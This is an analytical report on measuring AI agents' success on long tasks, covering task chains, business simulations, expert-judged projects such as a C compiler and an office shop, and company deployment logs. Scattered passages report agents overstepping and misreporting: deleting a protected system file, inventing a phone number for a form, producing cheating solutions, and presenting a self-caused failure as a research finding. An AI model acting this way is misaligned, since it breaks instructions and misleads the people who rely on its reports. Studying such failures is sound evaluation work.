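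They tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in all four settings. Success held steady or declined slowly over the first few extensions, then collapsed. The collapse came after very few extensions on web tasks and later on database and operating-system tasks. The robots' success fell steeply almost immediately.

A plateau followed by a collapse is what we would expect if errors build up or the agent runs out of room for what it needs to remember. A constant failure rate would instead cause the largest drop at the beginning. However, the extensions don't all add the same number of actions. If later ones add more, even a constant failure rate per action could produce a gentle decline followed by a steep one. Plotting success against the minimum number of actions would be a fairer test.

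Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures into seven types. Four arise as the agent works and made up 72.5% of failures: misreading its surroundings, misreading instructions, planning badly and compounding earlier mistakes. In a typical compounding error, an early database table wrongly includes deleted records and inflates every analysis that uses it. The other three types are false assumptions, running out of memory, and ignoring an instruction that is still in the record. In one case of the last type, an agent deleted a sensitive system file after being told not to change such files.

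An AI model sorted the failed runs into categories, and its labels agreed closely with one person's on 40 of them (a kappa of 0.84). Two human experts agreed with each other less well (0.61), which suggests that the categories overlap and that the exact percentages are not very reliable. Wang and colleagues conclude that better base models alone are unlikely to solve these problems. Their results from two 2025 models are weak evidence for this, because agents can now complete much longer tasks.

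The method can still show where an agent's success rate drops sharply. Adding the next few steps to an existing task takes little work, and the resulting change in score has fewer possible explanations than a difference in scores between unrelated tasks.

### Running a business for a simulated year

In a simulation, a decision can have consequences weeks later, which inserting extra steps into a task can't achieve. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had an agent run a simulated vending machine, which meant stocking it, setting prices and staying solvent. Agents sometimes did well for a long time and then failed, for example by misreading a delivery schedule and never recovering. These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context window, the text it can consider at once, filled up. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the agents had run out of memory.

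Vending-Bench 2, the successor from Andon Labs, covers a full year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 steps and adds dishonest suppliers. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness in both versions. Because an AI model plays the suppliers, an agent can get a better price when a supplier happens to be generous, or when the agent talks it into terms no real supplier would accept.

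Alibaba's Qwen team built its own simulation, which uses fixed rules for customers and for suppliers' prices. It uses an AI model only to put the suppliers' decisions into words. The agent starts with 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and has 365 simulated days to make as much money as it can from up to four online shops. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers come from data on Alibaba's marketplaces, and about a quarter of the suppliers turn fraudulent. Each action takes up part of a ten-hour simulated working day. Checking a balance takes 10 minutes, and opening a shop takes an hour.

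Eighteen models each ran the business five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the most, ending with an average of 1,431,425 yuan, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at bargaining and avoiding fraud but ranked in the middle on profit. Four models went bankrupt in at least one run. The developers' own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview led the ten open-weight models with 416,252 yuan and, by their measure, improved the most over the year. It would be worth having someone outside Alibaba repeat that comparison.

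The 18 models made 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. The most telling result is that 16 of the models showed no clear sign of learning to get lower prices over the year. A short task could not have shown this, because the benefits of experience take months of trading to appear.

These tasks simulate a year, but they are not year-long in the sense used for time horizons, which is based on how long a person would need. Opus 4.7 finished the year in 432 turns, just over one per simulated day, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628. At a minute per turn, a person would need about 7 hours for the first and 44 for the second. The tasks also have no set criterion for success, so an evaluator would have to choose one, such as doubling the starting money, before calculating a success rate.

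The simulation also tests the scaffold. It gives every model the same limit of 128,000 tokens and deletes the oldest material when the record nears that limit. This happened 1,495 times in 90 runs, about 17 times per run. An agent can remember deleted material only if it wrote it in one of 20 notes. The shared setup treats the models equally, but it might handicap a model that would do better with a longer record or a different kind of memory. In *Beyond pass@1*, however, adding a memory tool didn't improve long-task scores for any of the ten models.

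A run is cheap compared with human baselines. If the record averages 90,000 tokens once full, 432 turns use about 35 million input tokens and 2,628 turns use about 230 million. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that input would cost $35 to $230. Building the marketplace was the main expense, and extending the run past a year would cost the evaluator almost nothing.

But all five runs take place in one marketplace with the same dishonest suppliers, so they show how much an agent's results vary there, not how it would do in a different business. An evaluator would learn more from running the agent once in each of five different marketplaces than from running it fifty times in this one.

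### What a chain leaves out

The main objection to building long tasks from short ones is that a real project also requires someone to decide what to do, interpret unclear instructions and deal with the consequences of early choices. Fan and colleagues make this argument for their simulation, in which an agent has to explore and adapt to a changing environment. A chain of short tasks rarely requires either.

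METR's own data partly support the objection. METR scored its tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether a task is novel, involves real-time coordination or uses up a limited resource. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, according to figures quoted in *the length of horizons*, a LessWrong post. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the software tasks, each additional point of messiness was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the success rate, relative to what the task's length predicted. Joining 40 tidy tasks produces a much longer task that is hardly any messier, so an agent's score on it is weak evidence of how well the agent would do on a research paper that takes a week.

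METR's more recent *Progress Report* (2026) also describes agents that complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but do significantly worse when they need strategic judgment or have to anticipate an adversary. GPT-5.6 Sol's record with dishonest suppliers fits this pattern, although other models avoided fraud much better.

The reply is that a chain is meant to test one ability, working accurately for a long time, rather than to stand in for a whole project, and it costs a small fraction as much. A real project requires that ability along with several others, so an agent that loses track of 40 simple tasks is unlikely to manage 40 hours of difficult ones. When an agent fails a real project, it is hard to tell whether it planned badly or just slipped at step 300, and running it on a chain can show which.

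This reply works best when the agent fails, because success on a chain removes only one of the reasons to doubt that the agent could do a week-long project. Even failure can mislead, since requiring every part to be right can be stricter than real work, where people often discover a mistake days later and go back to fix it. A chain that lets the agent return to earlier parts would be a fairer test and would cost no more to build.

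### Having AI write the tasks

AI could in principle write tasks with the planning and ambiguity that chains lack, but this would replace only the $11,000 for setting up the task, out of the $88,000.

Experts also have to review the drafts. If a review takes four hours at $275 an hour and one draft in ten is good enough to keep, the reviews cost $11,000 per usable task, as much as writing it by hand. Li and colleagues kept 46 of 120 candidate tasks for the original Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, before they automated part of the construction for version 2.0. At that rate, reviews would cost about $2,900 per usable task, and the net saving would be $8,100. That is 9% of the full cost, or 37% for an evaluator that estimates human times and pays only for building.

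The evaluator could save another $11,000, the price of one complete solution, by having an AI model solve the task too. But a task that a current model can solve won't show the limit of what current models can do. The model may also misunderstand the task in the same way when it writes the solution and the scoring program, so that a wrong answer passes and another model's correct answer fails.

In November 2026, METR tested whether models can design evaluations. Kinniment and colleagues were measuring abilities relevant to AI research, and they chose this task, among others, because it depends on judgment. Models proposed new evaluations, and METR researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar",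 compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

These statements are probably compatible, because they concern different things. A grade relative to a bar rates the quality of a model's work, whereas a useful design is one that METR's staff would want to have. A competent proposal can still add nothing to the tests METR already runs, and a model whose work is only borderline may never produce a proposal worth using. If so, models became noticeably better at designing evaluations within a year but did not yet save METR any work.

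The result applies more to inventing evaluations than to writing tasks for an existing one. Deciding what is worth measuring requires the kind of judgment that agents are worst at. Writing another program-reconstruction task to an agreed template requires much less of it, and a computer can check most of the work. For now, using AI to write tasks is most likely to save money on templated tasks like these, which would add to the bias toward checkable work that automatic scoring already creates.

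## Open-ended projects judged by experts

Automatic scores, milestones and chains of short tasks all require someone to specify the task in advance. An evaluator can instead give an agent one large real project, keep a close record of the run, and ask experts in the field to judge the product. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) calls this an open-world evaluation. Typically the agent deals with live services or customers, the work would take a person days or weeks, and the evaluators read the agent's log instead of relying on one score. They also step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they want to test. The definition is loose, and some well-known cases ran in a sealed environment.

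Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Scores may rise faster than usefulness because companies train on similar tasks. An agent may also fail only because it met a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) or a usage limit. A person can step in to clear these in one run, but not in hundreds.

A single project can also have a much larger budget than each run in a suite of tasks. One of the cases below cost about $20,000 in computing. The suite of 30 week-long tasks in the earlier cost example needs 180 runs per model, which would cost $3.6 million at that price. A single project also avoids nearly all of the $2.64 million needed to build and time the suite's tasks before any agent starts work.

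An open-world evaluation is meant to find the most an agent can do under favorable conditions, whereas a time horizon describes how often an agent succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues want to use such evaluations as an early warning, because what agents can barely do now may soon be common. They accept that these evaluations are a poor way to rank models, since results can differ more between two runs of the same agent than between two agents.

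### Publishing an app

For their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in how the agent handled certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

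People stepped in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a crash in the scaffold. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it forgot where to find login details it had already received. The log also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The team may have encouraged this by telling the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

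The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for $25 of that, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Setup took eight hours of staff time and another $50 of computing. With staff time at the $275 an hour used in earlier examples, the trial cost about $3,250, not counting any time spent reading the log.

The trial shows that an agent can get through a real bureaucratic process almost unaided. It provides little evidence about week-long tasks, because almost all of the ten days was spent waiting. An experienced developer would probably need far less than 40 hours for an app this simple.

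Kapoor and colleagues also surveyed ten earlier projects and found that almost all lacked something readers need to interpret them. They recommend that evaluators state in advance what ability a run tests and what would follow from success. People may help with incidental obstacles, but the report should record when, why and how they did. Evaluators should do dry runs first, have a second agent watch for trouble during the run, publish the logs and report the cost.

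The record of human help matters most for determining what the agent did alone, but even a careful record involves judgment. For example, Kapoor and colleagues counted the scaffold's crash as an infrastructure fault, but a company considering the same scaffold might count it as a failure.

### Building a compiler

The $20,000 project was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in two weeks, without internet access. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file, did the work, merged it into the shared code and started again in a fresh session. After nearly 2,000 sessions, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. It passed 99%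 of most standard test suites.

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote none of the compiler, but he spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that kept the agents on track. His most important contribution came when the agents tried to compile Linux and all 16 kept hitting the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's work. He wrote a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could look for a different bug.

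Kapoor and colleagues list the human role in this project as "monitoring", which seems too weak because dividing up a problem that has stalled a team is a large part of a senior engineer's job. Carlini doesn't say how many hours he worked. If he worked 40, his time would add $11,000 to the cost of the project, more than half the price of the computing.

Experts' verdicts on the compiler depended on their standard of comparison. It was remarkable for an agent in February 2026 but is not a suitable replacement for GCC. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini himself lists serious defects. The compiler relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimizations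 turned off. The first complaint on the project's public issue tracker is titled "Hello world does not compile", which refers to the simplest program a beginner writes.

The agents reached their limit near the end of the project, when new features and fixes often broke things that had worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the defects but could not. A pass/fail score would not have shown these problems. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Repeating a project like this gives a rough measure of progress if the human help stays about the same.

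### Running a shop

Unlike a compiler, which can be checked against test suites and a reference program, a shop can be judged only by its customers and its accounts. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the safety-testing company that created the Vending-Bench simulation, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat program. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler, so the shop was partly simulated.

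The agent lost money. It turned down $100 for a $15 pack of soft drinks, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but it brought them back within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job.

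Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports better results in the next phase, when the agent ran on newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The business grew to three cities, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But the agent had also received new instructions, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and two other AI agents to work with, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the models. Anthropic attributes much of it to a rule requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

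The detailed records were useful here because the sales figures alone could have been misleading. Discounts fell by about 80% after one of the AI colleagues arrived as chief executive. But it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspects the shop became profitable despite the chief executive.

The business still needed a lot of human support. People moved the goods, approved purchases and rescued the agent from bad deals, including a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 US law. Anthropic hasn't published a budget or the number of hours people spent, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent saved any work, even in a profitable week.

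### Work held to an employee's standard

Experts can also judge more ordinary jobs by comparing the work with a professional's usual standard. In 2025, METR tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet this way on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of its passing work was ready to use without changes.

The gap was smaller, but still large, in a study of newer agents. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026) had software maintainers review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 70% of problems would produce acceptable solutions to about 35%. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't measure a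 trend, but both show that passing the tests is much easier than satisfying a maintainer.

Epoch AI applies a similar standard to tasks from its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI systems three of his tasks. Epoch AI reported that an article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked acceptable to him at first, but that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. By October the exercise had grown to 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Six models each received about the same background information as a new employee, and their own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

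The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure, because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. A program that checked only for a completed experiment and a written report would have passed this work.

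In November, Hong tested newer models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, and again none met the standard. This is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't yet make an agent a satisfactory employee. It is weaker evidence about how agents handle long tasks, since designing a graphic rarely takes a week, and the agents seem to have failed more because of poor judgment than because of the length of the work.

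The choice of tasks also makes failure more likely. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If evaluators retire every task that agents master, the agents will always fail the tasks that remain. The standard may also be strict, because managers often send back an employee's first draft. Mixing employees' drafts in with the agents' work, without telling the graders which was which, would show how often people meet the standard.

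Other evaluators have built larger benchmarks that rely on expert judgment. GDPval, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, with tasks based on the work of professionals who average 14 years of experience. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which it did at least as well.

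These benchmarks cover far more kinds of work than Epoch AI's test, but in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) find that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that an agent could take over a whole job. Human grading is also hard to sustain at this scale. GDPval's designers intended experts to grade the work, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly quote results from a version graded by AI.

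### What a single run can settle

One documented success is enough to show that a task is possible. Carlini's project showed that agents can write a compiler able to build Linux, which someone could reasonably have doubted before. Anyone can now download the code and try it. A success counts as this kind of evidence only if outsiders can check the product and the record shows which parts humans contributed. A government that wants to know whether agents can carry out some dangerous task may need only one such case before it acts.

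A single success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. An agent that completes a project 5% of the time has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding on its first attempt, so one success in one attempt shows, at 95% confidence, only that the true rate is above 5%. Even if an agent succeeded at seven of ten projects, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on projects of that kind would still run from 35% to 93%.

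Unreported failures weaken even these conclusions. Suppose 14 teams each try a project once, and the agent has a 5% chance of success each time. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 51% (1 − 0.95^14). If one team succeeds and only that team publishes, readers will see one success in one attempt. That result still shows that the agent can complete the project, but the published record is nearly useless for estimating how reliably it does so. It would help if teams announced projects before starting them, as clinical researchers do with drug trials.

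Human help is harder to correct for, because a small hint can determine whether an agent succeeds. In one of the projects that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, researchers asked two agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and produced solutions that cheated, but one succeeded with guidance from people. The table shows the human role in five projects.

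| Project | Duration | Computing cost | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app | 10 days, mostly waiting | $1,000 | Stepped in five times | Published, with small defects |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Wrote and revised the tests | Builds Linux, but inefficient |
| Office shop | Months | Not published | Moved stock, approved purchases, stopped bad deals | Losses, then mostly profitable weeks |
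| Web browser, by the software company Cursor | 1 week | $10,000 to $50,000 | Setup only | Shows simple sites, far from ready for use |
| Copy of the web framework Next.js, by Cloudflare | About 1 week | $1,100 | Worked with the agent | Covers 94% of the original's functions |

One of the two one-week software projects cost at least nine times as much as the other. The cheaper one had close human collaboration and could use existing tests, so its cost isn't a good estimate of what it would cost to have an agent do such a job alone.

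An agent's failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a different setup might have succeeded. The shop's losses in its first phase showed that one model with one set of tools couldn't run it profitably, but within months a different setup could. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This failure is more informative than the shop's because the human result gives a clear measure of how far the agents fell short, and the large budget makes it less likely that they just ran out of money. However, the test covered only one research problem, and the agents might have done better on another.

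### Paying for the judgment

The main expense of this approach is the experts' time. In the earlier cost example, each reviewer spent two hours on a week-long run that a program had already scored. When the experts' opinion is the only score, they need longer. The hours below are invented, and the rate is again $275:

| Work on each project | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts judge the product, 8 hours each | 16 | $4,400 |
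| One evaluator checks the log and the record of human help | 12 | $3,300 |
| The two experts compare and settle their grades, 1 hour each | 2 | $550 |
| Total | 30 | $8,250 |

Reviewing ten projects would cost $82,500, or $170,500 if each expert needed three days for the product instead of one. Ten projects in different fields could require 20 different experts, since someone who can judge a compiler may know nothing about running a shop.

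Twelve hours is enough to search the log but not to read it. Carlini's agents produced 140 million tokens of output, or roughly 105 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 7,000 hours to read all of it, which is more than three working years and would cost about $1.9 million. Evaluators therefore have to search the log with AI tools, which can miss things. Publishing the log gives outsiders a chance to find what was missed.

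Disagreement between graders adds to the price. If r is the correlation between two graders' marks, a standard formula from educational testing gives the reliability of the average of n graders:

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When METR had its own code graded, the grades correlated at about 0.9 among maintainers and 0.55 among contractors. At those correlations, an evaluator would have to average the grades of seven or eight contractors to match the reliability of one maintainer. At the speeds METR recorded, the contractors would need about an hour in total, compared with 3.5 minutes for the maintainer. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that all the graders make. A program that an agent has just written from scratch has no maintainer, so an evaluator may have only the less consistent graders available.

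On the earlier assumptions, the suite of 30 week-long tasks costs $54,000 per model once it exists. Ten projects cost $82,500 per model for review, plus $10,000 for computing at the app's price or $200,000 at the compiler's. Ignoring their setup costs, the projects are much cheaper for an evaluator that tests only a few models. The suite becomes cheaper overall from the twelfth model onward at the compiler's price, but only from the 69th at the app's price. Agents would very likely have saturated the suite before the 69th model.

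## Records of agents at work

Projects judged by experts are expensive because an evaluator has to find suitable work and then pay people to assess it. A company whose staff use agents every day already has deployment logs of thousands of real tasks, so nobody has to build any, and the staff's replies often show whether they were satisfied. The logs also include the vague requests and half-documented systems that test designers tend to leave out.

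But a log doesn't come with task lengths or pass marks. Researchers have to work these out afterwards, usually with AI models, because there is too much text for people to read.

### From transcript to score

Amy Deng's February 2026 note for METR documents the process in unusual detail. Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven METR technical staff in January. Deng wanted to estimate how much time the agent saved, but measuring success rates requires most of the same steps.

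GPT-4o first shortened the long transcripts by summarizing the agent's actions but keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then read the shorter versions, identified the tasks and decided which had succeeded. For the successful ones, it estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same result. Deng told it not to count any time for failed or abandoned work, setting up agents, or fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

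| Step | Who or what did it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing the transcript | GPT-4o | No separate check |
| Deciding which tasks succeeded | GPT-5 | No separate check, though some of the transcripts below included failures |
| Estimating the human time | GPT-5 | 34 estimates by METR staff |
| Measuring how long the person worked with the agent | A program that counted ten-minute windows with a typed message | 100 messages from one user, with no obvious errors |

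GPT-5's time estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of the staff's, and most were too long. They are accurate enough to tell a one-hour task from a week-long one, but not to sort tasks reliably into narrow bands such as two to four hours.

The judgments of success are a bigger worry. Deng's instructions treat a user's thanks, or a change of subject without complaint, as signs of success, but people also change the subject when they give up. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results for long tasks, where success is rare. Suppose agents succeed at 10% of week-long tasks, and the judge recognizes 90% of the successes but also counts 10% of the failures as successes. It will report a success rate of 18%, and half of the successes it reports will actually be failures.

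To measure what agents can do alone, the judge also has to recognize when a human helped. A message like "the bug is in the data loader" is certainly help, and "Good, now do the next part" probably isn't, but many messages fall between the two.

Privacy limits how well anyone else can check these decisions. Transcripts can contain unreleased code, passwords and personal details. If a model reads them, fewer employees have to, and the company can publish totals without the transcripts. OpenAI omitted points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from one graph, which reduces noise and makes individuals harder to identify. METR could publish example transcripts alongside the human and AI estimates, but a company would rarely want to do that with its confidential research.

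### How much time agents saved at METR

For each of seven people, Deng divided the time their tasks would have taken without AI by the time they spent on them with the agent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on how much more productive people became.

People don't use agents all day. Someone who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a gain of 2.5 times. Agents also lead people to do things they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of one staff member's work, these extras accounted for about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. If that person worked 10 times as fast with AI and the extras were worthless, the useful gain would be 5.3 times. Epoch AI gives the same caveat for its estimates of the effort behind OpenAI's Codex software,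 because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

Several staff members also estimated their own gains, and all of them gave figures below the ones Deng had calculated.

The person with the largest gain ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others rarely ran more than one. METR's randomized trial could not have captured this because its developers did one task at a time. Running agents in parallel is also a reason to keep time savings separate from agents' ability, since someone who supervises three mediocre agents might save more time than someone who waits for one good one.

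### OpenAI's studies of its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses the company's logs to estimate how often coding agents succeed. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had done what they were asked. The requests came from across OpenAI's research organization, including from managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

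Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These longer tasks approach a week in length, but an agent that completes them while someone corrects its course has not shown that it could finish them alone.

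OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) separates out the tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for two task lengths, shown in the first two rows below. The other rows come from fitting METR's success curve to those rates, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

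| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Predicted success on a 40-hour task | 2% | 13% |

Two points determine the curve exactly, so the fitted rows are only a rough guide. They suggest the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its tests. The 80% horizon hardly changed because the curve became flatter, as agents improved more, relative to where they started, on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

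The prediction for 40-hour tasks extrapolates to tasks seven times as long as the midpoint of the longer group. Neither EconoTimes nor The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a success rate for tasks longer than eight hours. The logs therefore do not establish the success rate on week-long tasks, though a rate above 35% would be surprising if longer tasks are harder.

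Counting only unaided successes can also understate what agents could do alone. A researcher who sees an agent taking a slow route may step in to save an hour, even if the agent would have finished eventually. The log then records that the task needed help, and nobody can find out whether the agent would have succeeded without it.

Success also varied widely with the type of work. EconoTimes reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Task length may explain part of this gap, since checking a training run can be quick. Still, a single time horizon for "AI research" hides a lot of variation between jobs.

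OpenAI's usage figures are easier to collect than success rates but harder to interpret. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. That is about 46 hours a day, more than a human working week. But agents can run that long without producing anything useful, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

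In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The trade was hypothetical, so the answer is better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

### Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon has comparable data on use inside Google. Naam compares both companies' figures with the best models' test-based 80% horizon at the start of September, which was 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that agents reached 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The 12-minute figure is not far from the 16 minutes in the table above, although both depend on a fitted curve.

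Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The Rundown AI reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

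Anthropic's figure includes work done under supervision, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's rates of unaided success. It also weights each task by how long a person would need, so one 40-hour task counts as much as 40 one-hour tasks. This weighting is sensible for measuring how much work has shifted to agents, but a few misjudged long tasks could change the total considerably. Claude provides some of the ratings. Using another company's model as the judge would at least remove the risk that a model favors its own work. METR's study did this, with GPT-5 assessing transcripts of Claude.

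### Why tests and logs disagree

Naam argues from real-use data that test-based forecasts are badly wrong. For the same models, test-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the internal figures are 12 and 9 minutes, the test-based estimates are a little over six hours. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's tests would predict.

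The ratios depend heavily on which models Naam compares. OpenAI's ratio rises from 33 to 133 when he uses the best available models instead of matched ones. In both cases, he estimated the test-based figures from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, rather than measuring them directly. Critics have questioned whether the index is suitable for this.

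A more important objection is that some real users' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to satisfy, and these may appear in the log as failures. Test designers try to remove such tasks. The table shows the effect of impossible requests for an invented agent with a true 50% horizon of 10 hours and a steepness of 1, assuming that their share is the same at every task length.

| Requests that nobody could satisfy | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
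|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 10% | 8 hours | 75 minutes |
| 15% | 7 hours | 38 minutes |
| 19% | 6.2 hours | 7.5 minutes |
| 20% | 6 hours | None |

If 19% of requests are impossible, the measured 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of 20, even though the agent is no worse. At 20% there is no 80% horizon, because even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. The true share of impossible requests at OpenAI or Google might be far lower, but an 80% horizon calculated from a log is so sensitive to this share that a ratio of 33 is weak evidence of how much tests exaggerate agents' abilities.

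Errors in the estimated human times also shorten the fitted 80% horizon, because they make success appear to fall more gently as tasks get longer. If the errors were as large as those METR's judge made, and task lengths were spread as in the earlier example about overestimated tasks, correcting for the errors would raise the October figure from 16 minutes to about half an hour.

The 50% horizon is a better basis for comparison because impossible requests affect it much less. Even on this measure, leading agents have a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tests, 18 times the 2.2 hours fitted to OpenAI's October data. Impossible requests alone could explain this gap only if they made up nearly half of all requests.

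Part of the remaining gap may come from how the two sides count hours. METR's horizons are based on people who are new to a project, while its transcript judge, and possibly OpenAI's classifier, estimated times for an engineer who already knew it. On the four short issues from METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. If that ratio held here, 2.2 hours of an insider's time would equal 11 to 40 hours of a newcomer's, which would close much or all of the gap. This is speculative because the ratio comes from only those four issues.

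Kinniment and colleagues also reported that agents did worse on costlier tasks, which implies horizons nearer to OpenAI's figures and so narrows the gap between the two kinds of evidence. This supports Naam's view that cheap, easily checked tests overstate agents' abilities, and suggests that better tests could reduce the problem.

Someone deciding what to delegate can rely on Naam's conclusion that a 40-hour horizon on METR's tests does not mean an agent will finish half of the week-long jobs in an office. The logs are weaker evidence for the claim that agents' underlying abilities are 33 times smaller than the tests suggest.

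### When people change what they delegate

The tasks in a log also change from month to month. OpenAI found that median agent use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. People whose use grows that much are almost certainly giving agents different tasks.

If they give better agents harder tasks, the log will understate progress. The following success rates, all for tasks of the same length, are invented:

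| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 60% | 70% |
| Success on difficult tasks | 20% | 35% |
| Share of delegated tasks that are difficult | 20% | 70% |
| Overall success in the log | 52% | 46% |

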